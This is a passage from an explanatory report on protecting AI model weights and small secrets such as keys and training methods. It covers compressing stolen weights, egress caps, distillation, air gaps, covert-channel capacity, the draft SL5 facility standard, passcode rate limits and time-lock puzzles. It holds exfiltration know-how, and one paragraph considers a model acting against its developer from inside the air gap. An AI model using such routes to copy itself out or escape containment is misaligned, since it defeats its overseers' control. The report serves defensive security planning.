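| Compressed further | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84% | 6.6 days |
| Smallest | 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 5.5 days |

Agreement is the share of positions in a text at which the compressed model and the original give the highest probability to the same token. It is hard to translate into ability, because many of the disagreements will be between two equally good words, but in a long task a few bad choices can be enough to fail. Unsloth calls the smallest version "surprisingly usable". A defender would calculate a floor of 52 days from the 16-bit format, but a thief content with the smallest version would need five and a half days.

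*Kimi-K3-GGUF*, an independent set of measurements by qtum, reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a short sample of encyclopedia text, the full-quality version scored 1.35 and Unsloth's smallest version scored 1.88. qtum's 540 GB version, which also removes 7% of the model's specialised components, scored 1.96. A version that stored most of the model at about 1.1 bits per parameter failed completely, with a perplexity of around 500,000. qtum concludes that about 1.56 bits per parameter is the practical minimum for most of the model.

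That minimum applies to one widely used program, and to copies that have to work as soon as somebody loads them. After about 11 hours of preparatory measurements, qtum took less than three hours on one machine to produce a compressed version. Compression on this scale takes the attacker hours of computing and saves days of copying.

### Compression for theft

A thief can compress a model further than an ordinary user can, because a stolen copy need not work straight away. The thief can repair it afterwards with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by compressing two small open models, repairing them, and testing them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

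| Model | Bits per parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model kept nearly all of its score at 1.15 bits per parameter, a 14-fold reduction in size. Repairing it took only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The damage was somewhat worse than the test score indicates, since the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose by about half.

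The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, almost half of its margin over guessing. But Brown and colleagues repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so it is unclear whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

They report 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs in their abstract. The upper end depends on a model with 70 billion parameters, for which they measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. This error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They didn't run the compressed model on any test, citing limited resources.

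There is reason to doubt that it would have done well. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, then by information theory, storing them at 0.1 bits each would leave at least 87% of the squared error that comes from replacing every weight with the average. So either the weights of large models have an enormous amount of structure, or the measured error was low mainly because the weights are small numbers. Still, one experiment's failure to establish 0.1 bits does not rule it out.

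For the model with a trillion parameters, the consequences are large:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time to copy at 10 Mbit/s | Highest cap that guarantees one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 185 Mbit/s |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 46 Mbit/s |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 32 hours | 13 Mbit/s |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 2.8 hours | 1.2 Mbit/s |

A service that generates a trillion tokens a day needs about 18 Mbit/s even after compressing its answers. It can guarantee a day's delay if the thief needs 4 bits per parameter, but not if 1.15 is enough. An operator with less traffic can add a safety margin by setting its cap low enough to delay the theft of a much smaller file than anyone has yet produced.

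### Text, images and video

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the service's daily users, and can turn a tenth of what those accounts receive to carrying stolen data. The researchers' inputs give these times:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
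|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about eight points with slightly milder compression, so the right-hand column is based on more compression than the experiments achieved without a noticeable loss. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the text-only theft would take about 430 days.

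Even so, what the service sends to its users matters far more than how well the thief compresses the weights. Adding images, voice and video multiplies the traffic by nearly 40,000, so an egress cap gives almost no protection to a site that serves video. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that produce the final images, voice and video, so that only text has to leave the servers holding the language model's weights. This seems the most valuable of their proposals, though it does not protect the video model's weights.

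None of these times is a physical floor. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could take over the text service's whole outgoing connection and copy the uncompressed model in 1.2 days, or the compressed one in 54 minutes.

The researchers also tried to protect the weights themselves. Extra training to make a model harder to compress increased the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%, which would add at most about half a day to a theft that takes five and a half days. They also tested regularly rearranging the weights, much like shuffling the neurons. An attacker could largely undo this for a single layer, although recovering the whole model was much harder.

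As a defence, the researchers recommend a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy left. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and it survived a short period of further training without errors. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark may help investigators trace a stolen model, but it doesn't slow the theft.

### Secrets that are small from the start

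Many valuable secrets are too small for a cap on outgoing data to matter. An ordinary encryption key has 256 bits or fewer, which takes at most 26 microseconds to send at 10 Mbit/s and just over four minutes at one bit per second. A page of English text takes about 24,000 bits, so an uncompressed hundred-page account of how a company trains its models would take about a quarter of a second at the faster rate.

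Such an account could be worth nearly as much as the weights to a thief with a large data centre. The thief would still have to train the model, which may take months, but the defenders cannot interrupt this because it happens on the thief's own machines after the breach. A developer that protects its weights with an egress cap therefore needs another way to protect its training methods, such as limiting who can read them.

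An attacker can also do harm with a message that contains no secret. Forging an instruction to make a payment or open a gate takes a few hundred bits, and so does asking an outside accomplice for help. A limit on volume cannot rule out messages this short if the system can send any answers at all. Big-key cryptography can enlarge some keys, but there is no comparable way to enlarge a training method that somebody has to read or an instruction that somebody has to obey.

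### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can distill someone else's model by signing up as a customer, asking a very large number of questions and training on the answers.

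In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on a large scale. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

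These are allegations by one side in a political and commercial rivalry. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy called them pure slander, PC Gamer reported. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. However, Anthropic has published its own figures, attributing 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to The Next Web.

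If the answers in those exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would come to about 34 GB uncompressed, less than a fiftieth of the 2 TB model. They would also be less than 2% of the daily output of a service that generates a trillion tokens a day. The cap has to allow them because they are the product customers pay for. Checking that the answers come from the model doesn't help either, since the competitor wants genuine answers.

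The resulting copies are less capable than the originals. In its April memo, the White House conceded that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Defense One (2026). It added that they perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Brown and colleagues also note that distilled models typically do significantly worse than the model they learned from.

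The scores that Unsloth lists for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 fit this description:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, two settings) | 43.5 and 56.0 | 53.3 and 63.0 |

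Kimi K3 matches or slightly beats Fable 5 on half of these tests and falls 7 to 10 points behind on the last two. The gaps can be much wider on harder tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release of its successor, reports near parity with Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of command-line tasks, but 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed model on a test of rebuilding entire programs. These comparisons cannot show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot also did a lot of its own training, but they suggest that a company can come close to a leading model on many tasks without stealing its weights.

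An egress cap can therefore delay the theft of an exact copy while doing almost nothing to stop someone from building a fairly good imitation. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures require developers to tell distillers from customers. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary users would exceed.

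Limiting the information in each answer would be a firmer restriction. If the strong model sent out only ten bits per response, as in the ten-question method, 16 million exchanges could reveal at most 20 MB about it. But customers would also get only ten bits per response from the strong model.

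## Air gaps and unintended channels

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. It sets the rate r in the copying-time formula to zero, so even a ten-bit message never arrives over the network. A remote attacker also loses the usual way in and the chance to experiment. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, a review of threats to electricity networks, points out that malware carried across an air gap can only carry out a preplanned attack, because the attacker gets no immediate feedback on whether it worked.

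No working site is completely closed, however. An AI data centre takes in electricity, spare parts, software updates and training data, and it gives off heat, noise and radio waves. Staff go in and out every day, and results have to leave the site to be of any use. Any of these could carry information, so the delay an air gap provides depends on the fastest channel.

### One-way links

Organisations that need to move data across an air gap often use a one-way link, also called a data diode. A common design connects two computers with an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Even an intruder who controls the software on both computers can't send data back through the fibre, which is a big advantage over a firewall.

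The direction of a one-way link affects which attacks it hinders. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *One-Way Flow Mechanisms*, describes links that let data into a more sensitive system but not out of it. A power station might instead want a link that carries readings out but no commands in. That would help against sabotage but would not slow data theft.

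New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires a high-assurance diode on one-way gateways into any network classified confidential or above. Its *Diodes* (2025) explains that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it much harder to launch an attack and extract the results by the same path. It also recommends monitoring how much data crosses the diode, since a sudden change may indicate malicious activity.

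A strictly one-way link makes it hard to know whether the data arrived. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, illustrates this with a payroll program. An ordinary part of the program tells a secret part to calculate someone's pay, then resets the hours worked to zero. The reset may wipe the hours before the secret part has read them. Waiting for the secret part to confirm that it has read them avoids this, but the secret part can then leak information through how long it takes to confirm.

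Moskowitz and Kang's solution is a buffer called the pump. It stores each message, confirms receipt itself after a partly random delay, and passes the message on when the secret side is ready. The delay follows the secret side's recent average speed, so the pump hardly slows normal traffic. The pump makes the leak much smaller but doesn't eliminate it, and Moskowitz and Kang call the design only "quasi-secure". Bulk training data doesn't need this compromise, since the sender can transmit every file several times without waiting for an answer.

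### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied leaks of this kind for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. He listed six ways it might do so and sorted them into three categories:

- storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read;
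- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which could encode a few bits or tens of bits in its amount;
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how fast the rest of the computer runs.

The last category is one type of unintended channel, a physical effect such as timing, sound or radio emission that can carry information although nobody designed it to.

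A program that never calls another program can't leak anything, but Lampson considered this restriction quite impractical, because it would forbid even routine requests to the operating system, which can carry a signal. The alternative is to find and block every channel. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

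A list of known leaks can't guarantee a floor on breach time, because the list may be incomplete. A physical barrier is a better basis for one. For example, a sealed metal room weakens radio signals from everything inside it, including sources nobody has thought of.

Lampson also noted that a program can communicate reliably through any nonzero effect on the computer's performance, however small. Noise slows the channel but doesn't close it. Because blocking a channel completely could take a lot of resources, he suggested limiting its capacity as a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in a 1975 reply. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

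An example from Moskowitz and Kang shows how much reducing a leak can slow a system. In their database, an update goes through only if all 15 users accept it, and one user can send a secret signal by accepting or refusing. The system can obscure the signal by making users refuse at random. By their formulas, a 10% chance of refusal for each user cuts the leak by about 85%, but an honest update then takes nearly five attempts on average. At 30%, the leak falls by more than 99%, but an honest update takes over 200 attempts on average.

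### Channel capacity

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information can pass through a noisy channel. His formula, in the notation of MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem*, is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the available frequency range) in hertz, and S and N are the average powers of the signal and the noise in that range. With long enough codes, a sender can transmit at a rate as close to C as they like with as few errors as they like. No code allows reliable communication above C. A more intelligent attacker might design a better code than anyone has today, but once B, S and N are fixed, it can't reliably carry more than C.

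For a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz, the formula gives:

| Signal relative to noise (S/N) | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 bit/s |
| 10 | 3,500 bit/s |
| 1 | 1,000 bit/s |
| 0.01 | 14 bit/s |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 bit/s |

If a signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, shielding that weakens it a hundredfold reduces the channel's capacity by only about two-thirds. The same shielding cuts the capacity a hundredfold if the signal is only a hundredth as strong as the noise. Moderate shielding around a strong source may therefore reduce capacity much less than its rating suggests.

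The attacker may also be able to change B, S and N. Software on the machine could make it emit more strongly or over a wider range of frequencies, and an accomplice could bring the receiver closer. A defender who wants a physical floor has to assume the strongest signal the equipment could produce and the best receiver that could get near it. The formula assumes that the noise is a steady, even hiss. Other kinds of noise with the same power let more information through, so a capacity calculated from noise power alone may be too low.

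Limiting the signal's power is more reliable than limiting its frequencies. A wider band lets in more noise, so the capacity levels off at about 1.44 × S/N₀ bits per second, where S is the received signal power and N₀ is the noise power per hertz. A defender who knows the strongest signal that could reach a receiver can therefore bound the capacity without knowing which frequencies the attacker will choose.

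The resulting limit can be very high. If a trillionth of a watt reaches a receiver whose only noise is thermal noise at room temperature, the limit is about 360 Mbit/s, enough to carry 2 TB in 12 hours. Shielding and distance would have to weaken the signal by another factor of 3.6 million to bring the limit down to 100 bit/s. Real surroundings are usually noisier than this, and an attacker may not be able to produce a signal with such a wide bandwidth. But the calculation shows that physics alone doesn't make unintended channels slow, so a defender has to engineer the low capacity and then measure it.

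### Measured speeds

Researchers have achieved much lower speeds in practice. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 kinds of unintended channel, with reported distances from a few centimetres to more than 30 metres. Sending 256 bits takes less than a second on the fastest and between 32 and 256 hours on the slowest, so the rates range from a few hundred bits per second down to about one bit per hour.

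These figures assume that the attacker's software is already running inside, that a receiver is within range, and that nothing interferes with the signal. Park and colleagues note that transfers in real conditions are often considerably slower and may take from a few minutes to several days. But the figures come from small research projects, and an attacker with more skill or better equipment might exceed them.

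The US Department of Defense set thresholds for such leaks in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bit/s as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print. The chapter accepts rates below 1 bit/s in most settings. It also requires that, wherever possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

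The table shows how long secrets of different sizes would take to leak at these rates. The 144 GB file is the same model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which researchers have achieved with little loss only on a much smaller model.

| Rate | Weights (2 TB) | Compressed weights (144 GB) | 100 pages of text | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 500,000 years | 37,000 years | 28 days | 4 minutes |
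| 100 bit/s | 5,000 years | 365 years | 7 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 13 days | 2.4 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |

An attacker would need a channel thousands of times faster than those in the survey to get a full set of uncompressed weights out within six months. Using many machines at once could make up some of the difference. Ten thousand servers, each leaking 100 bit/s, would together reach 1 Mbit/s if the receivers could tell all the signals apart. The defender therefore has to limit the total leak rate for the site, as with egress caps.

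### When capacity is the wrong measure

The same channels barely delay the theft of a key, even at the 1 bit/s that the Orange Book accepts. The Orange Book treats low-rate channels as a smaller threat than high-rate ones, which is true for large files but can be badly wrong for small secrets.

Moskowitz and Kang make this point with a channel whose capacity is exactly zero. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes

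1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

units, so the average rate is n/(2^n − 1), which approaches zero as the message gets longer. Capacity describes this long-run rate. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. If each unit is a second, 20 bits take 12 days and a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. In another of their examples, a channel delivers 100 bits at once and then nothing but noise. Its capacity is also zero, and it could give away more than a third of a key.

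They propose adding a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. This is close to what a floor on breach time requires. A defender would start from the shortest message that could do serious harm and calculate how quickly it could get out. That may take centuries at a site that protects only model weights, but seconds if the site also holds keys or short training secrets.

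Limiting how long a secret stays useful would help more than slowing the channel further. For example, a 256-bit key that leaks at one bit per minute will expire before the thief has all of it if keys are replaced every hour, though the thief could still use it to decrypt messages recorded earlier. A training method can't be made to expire this way, because it stays valuable until competitors learn it.

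### Carrying data out

A person carrying a hard drive can move data much faster than any channel in the survey. Taking a 20 TB drive out of the building over the course of an hour moves data at an average of 44 Gbit/s. The 10 Mbit/s cable from earlier would take 185 days to move the same amount.

A thief who carries the weights out on a drive must first copy them onto it. At 250 megabytes per second, a typical speed for a large hard drive, copying 2 TB takes just over two hours. Ten drives working in parallel would take 13 minutes, and solid-state drives are many times faster. The physical floor is therefore only minutes or hours, unless something limits how fast the machines holding the weights can write to a drive.

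Beyond that, the protection consists of searches, locked ports and guards. These can be very effective, because a thief has to come in person and risks getting caught. But the time they add depends on people doing their jobs and not being persuaded to do otherwise. Searches also have to find very small objects. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, more than enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

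### Carrying an attack in

In the best-known attack on an isolated site, the malicious program Stuxnet got into a nuclear facility in Iran in 2010. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* names infected USB drives as one suspected way in. The article adds that similar attacks have reached air-gapped systems on military bases and the International Space Station, and that the people who connect such drives may just be curious or trying to help.

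Stuxnet's purpose was sabotage, which doesn't require any data to leave. So even the strictest limit on outgoing information sets no floor on the breach time of such an attack. Only a program has to cross the gap, and a program is tiny compared with model weights.

The lack of feedback did restrict the attackers, who had to plan for whatever their software might encounter. This restriction may weaken as AI improves, since software that can make its own decisions needs less advance planning. An AI data centre is also an unusual target because it has the hardware to run a very capable agent and probably stores a copy of one.

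Training data poses a similar problem. A developer may bring in huge amounts of text, images and code from the internet, and an attacker can plant material there to influence the model. A one-way link would let it through. The draft SL5 standard for AI security requires incoming data to wait in a physically separate staging area. Automated systems screen it, and people review at least a sample of what those systems flag. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

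### An air-gapped AI facility

The rest of the SL5 draft combines most of these defences. Every machine on the protected network must sit in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and, where safety rules allow, no windows. The enclosure blocks radio signals and muffles sound. Separate power conditioning prevents anyone from inferring what the machines are doing by monitoring the power line. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that hold the most sensitive models get a second layer of shielding.

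Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. At least two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. A thief therefore has to recruit or deceive a second insider, which is an obstacle but not a physical limit. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. A US government vault door is rated at 10 man-minutes against forced entry, so it would hold off a single intruder for longer than the five-minute response time, but not the 15-minute one.

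The draft also aims to make the data useless to anyone who copies it. The weights would stay encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chips, which would resist tampering and run only approved code. A thief who stole a storage drive would get only scrambled data. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short of this. For example, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on the computer's main processor, and the manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attack.

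Encryption also protects copies of the weights that travel between sites on disk. However, someone who copies an encrypted disk in transit then needs only the key, which is small enough to leak from the site in under three seconds at 100 bit/s. An operator could reduce this risk by splitting the file across two disks, each of which looks like random noise without the other, and sending them separately so that a thief would have to intercept both.

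### What isolation costs

Sending updates by disk would make it much harder to train one model across several sites because of the delay between deliveries. If the machines normally exchange updates after every ten-second step, a site that gets one disk a day has to do 8,640 steps on its own between deliveries. One drive can easily hold a 2 TB update for a trillion-parameter model, and a daily delivery of that size averages 185 Mbit/s, so capacity isn't the obstacle. The draft mentions daily exchanges only for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. This kind of training may suit disks better because each site can spend much of its time producing attempts.

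Putting everything and everyone in one place would avoid the problem, but staff would have to live nearby. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to the desert because none of them want to. The draft therefore lets offices in cities like San Francisco connect to the protected network over encrypted lines, as long as each office meets the same building rules. Every line needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

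This network is air-gapped only in a loose sense, because its traffic passes through the outside world. There, cryptography and the equipment that performs it separate the network from the internet. An attacker who could subvert both encryption devices would have a connection to the protected network, though not a direct one to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance lines well enough against a state. If no one can, far more of the data would have to travel by disk, and offices in distant cities might have to close.

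Nobody has built such a facility yet. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an Institute for Progress policy proposal, that no existing site or security plan can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The draft targets 2028 or 2029 and focuses on construction and hardware because developers can't add these at short notice. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, warns on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path this level of security will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

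### Questions the draft leaves open

Several of the missing details determine how long a leak would take. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how much the shielded racks should weaken a signal, whether the enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Without a figure for the shielding, nobody can work out S in Shannon's formula or calculate the capacity of the remaining unintended channels. The margin for the weights is probably large enough that this doesn't matter much, but the design has no known floor on breach time for keys and training methods.

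A government would normally accredit a facility of this kind, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer do it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The two safes that failed their retests are a reason to doubt that it does, and a company in a hurry to start training has an incentive to pass its own facility.

The current draft also has no measures specifically for a model that acts against its developer, although many of the defences against states would help. Such a model starts inside the air gap, so nobody needs to carry it across, and it may get feedback that Stuxnet's makers never had. In the same talk, Thiergart argued that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. Thiergart did not estimate how much time.

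## Hardware rate limits and delays built from computation

Egress caps and air gaps do little to protect a secret as short as a passcode or an encryption key. An attacker who can't copy such a secret may still guess it. To slow the guessing, designers can build a device that accepts only a few guesses per second, or they can rely on mathematics that takes an enormous amount of computation to undo. The device's speed is a physical property of one chip, while the amount of computation depends on the best known method, and AI systems found several better methods in 2026.

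### How a chip limits guesses

Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, a page of the company's security guide, describes a widely used example. An iPhone combines the passcode with the UID, a secret number unique to that device, and puts the result through a calculation with many repetitions. Apple sets the number of repetitions so that one attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. The owner hardly notices, but a thief who wants to try every code has to wait that long each time:

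| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters or digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |
| Eight lower-case letters or digits | 2.8 trillion | 7,150 years |

The UID matters even more than the 80 milliseconds. If a thief could copy the encrypted data and test codes elsewhere, 10,000 machines of the same speed could try all the six-digit codes in 8 seconds and all the six-character codes in under five hours. But every attempt needs the UID, so it has to run on the phone's own chip, even if the attacker is an AI agent with a data centre.

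Apple adds much longer waits on top. On the lock screen, the first three wrong codes add no wait. The fourth adds a one-minute wait, and the waits then grow to 5 minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, three hours and, after the ninth, eight hours. Ten guesses therefore take 12 hours and 21 minutes. After the tenth, the phone stops accepting codes until someone connects it to a computer, and the owner can also set it to erase everything at that point. The Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one, enforces the waits. Restarting the phone restarts the current wait.

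These longer waits are rules that a component follows, whereas the 80 milliseconds is the time the chip takes to do a calculation. MacRumors' *iPhone Cracking Methods Like GrayKey Box Can Guess a Six-Digit Password* (2018) reports that GrayKey, a forensic tool that police forces used, took 11 hours on average to guess a six-digit code. Trying codes at 80 milliseconds each, with no other delay, would take the same average time, so the tool seems to have got past the escalating waits but been unable to speed up the calculation. Apple has since redesigned the hardware.

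This protection depends on the attacker being unable to read the secret UID out of the chip or reset the count of wrong guesses. An attacker who reset the count would still need 80 milliseconds per guess. One who read out the UID could move the guessing to other machines, which would nearly eliminate the floor.

Strict limits on attempts also create a risk for the owner. A Mac allows ten attempts at the login window after it starts up, and up to 30 more through its recovery options, before the data becomes permanently unreadable. Malicious software could destroy the data by using up the attempts, so Apple does not enforce these limits while the owner is logged in. Malicious software could use up a lifetime budget for outgoing data in the same way.

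### Ranking the guesses

The chip sets a floor on the time per guess, not on the time to success. If each guess takes τ seconds and the attacker needs g of them, then

t = g × τ

The chip fixes τ, but g depends on how the owner chose the code and how well the attacker can predict the choice. Suppose the attacker tries codes in order of likelihood, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. The chance of success within g guesses is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_g. It equals g/N if the owner picked at random from N codes, and is higher if some codes are more popular.

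People choose four-digit codes very unevenly. In 2012 Nick Berry of the consultancy DataGenetics counted 3.4 million four-digit passwords from leaked databases. Nearly 11% were 1234, 6% were 1111 and almost 2% were 0000, so the three guesses that an iPhone allows without an extra wait would have matched more than one in six. The 426 most popular codes covered half of the passwords. Trying those 426 takes 34 seconds at 80 milliseconds each. If the codes were random, reaching the same 50% chance would take nearly seven minutes.

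Some of those passwords probably protected nothing important, and people may take more care with a phone. Markert and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, therefore asked 1,220 people to choose a code for unlocking a phone. Against an attacker who gets 10, 30 or 100 guesses, six-digit codes offered little or no more protection than four-digit ones, although there are a hundred times as many of them. Apple's lists of codes that trigger a warning, 274 with four digits and 2,910 with six, also made little difference. The researchers thought a list would have to cover about a tenth of all codes to be worthwhile.

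Knowing something about the owner also helps an attacker guess the code. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012) studied how people choose the codes for bank cards. They estimated that a competent thief who tried codes based on the victim's birthday, which is usually on a document in the same wallet, could use a card from one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets. An AI agent could easily collect this sort of information about a great many people. A more capable attacker gains most against a guess limit by better ranking which codes to try first.

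If a machine picks the code at random from N possibilities, ranking guesses by likelihood does not help, and the attacker's chance of finding the code within g guesses is at most g/N. The counting argument for big random keys gives the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee limits only the probability of success, because even a clumsy attacker may guess right the first time. An attacker with an hour before defenders respond would find a random six-digit code in 4.5% of attacks, and a random six-character code in about one in 48,000.

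A limit on the total number of guesses holds no matter how long the attacker waits. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. However, an attacker who doesn't care which phone opens could try ten codes on each of 100,000 phones and expect to open about one. Like egress caps at several sites, limits on each device don't cap the total across devices.

### Time-lock puzzles

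An iPhone's delay comes from a repeated calculation that has to run on a particular chip. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto*, tried to create a delay from repeated calculation alone, which would work on any computer. They wanted to send messages into the future, such as a sealed bid that nobody could open before an auction closed. Their puzzle works as follows:

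1. The author picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n.
2. The author also publishes a starting number a and a number of steps t.
3. The solver squares a, divides by n and keeps only the remainder, then squares that remainder and divides again, and so on t times. The final result is a^(2^t) mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.
4. The result reveals the key to an encrypted message.

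With n = 33, a = 2 and t = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so a thousand computers are no faster than one, at least by any method that Rivest and colleagues knew. A key search, by contrast, can be divided among a thousand computers, with each trying a thousandth of the keys.

The author doesn't have to wait, because anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. When the powers of a number are divided by n, the remainders repeat in a cycle whose length divides (p − 1)(q − 1). In the example, n is 33 = 3 × 11, so this product is 2 × 10 = 20. The exponent 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20, and 2¹² = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, the same answer as before. The shortcut saves little here, but with a 2,000-bit n it replaces 80 trillion squarings with a few thousand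 multiplications.

The delay therefore holds only if nobody can find p and q from n and there is no other shortcut through repeated squaring. The difficulty of finding p and q also protects RSA, one of the most common forms of encryption. To set the delay, the author has to predict, perhaps decades ahead, how fast anyone will be able to do a single squaring.

### The LCS35 puzzle

Rivest tested such a prediction in April 1999, when the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary, by publishing a puzzle called LCS35 with a 616-digit n and 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. He intended it to take about 35 years for someone who started at once and switched to a faster computer every year. He relied on an industry forecast that chips would become about 13 times faster by 2012, and allowed for another factor of five by 2034.

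Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the solution in April 2019 after running the calculation for about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. Another team, led by Simon Peffers, was weeks from finishing. That team had started much later but expected the calculation to take only two months, because it used a reprogrammable chip with a circuit designed for fast squaring.

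| | Squarings per second (average) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's plan | 72,000 | 35 years |
| Fabrot's desktop processor | 720,000 | 3.5 years |
| Peffers's special chip | 15 million | 2 months |

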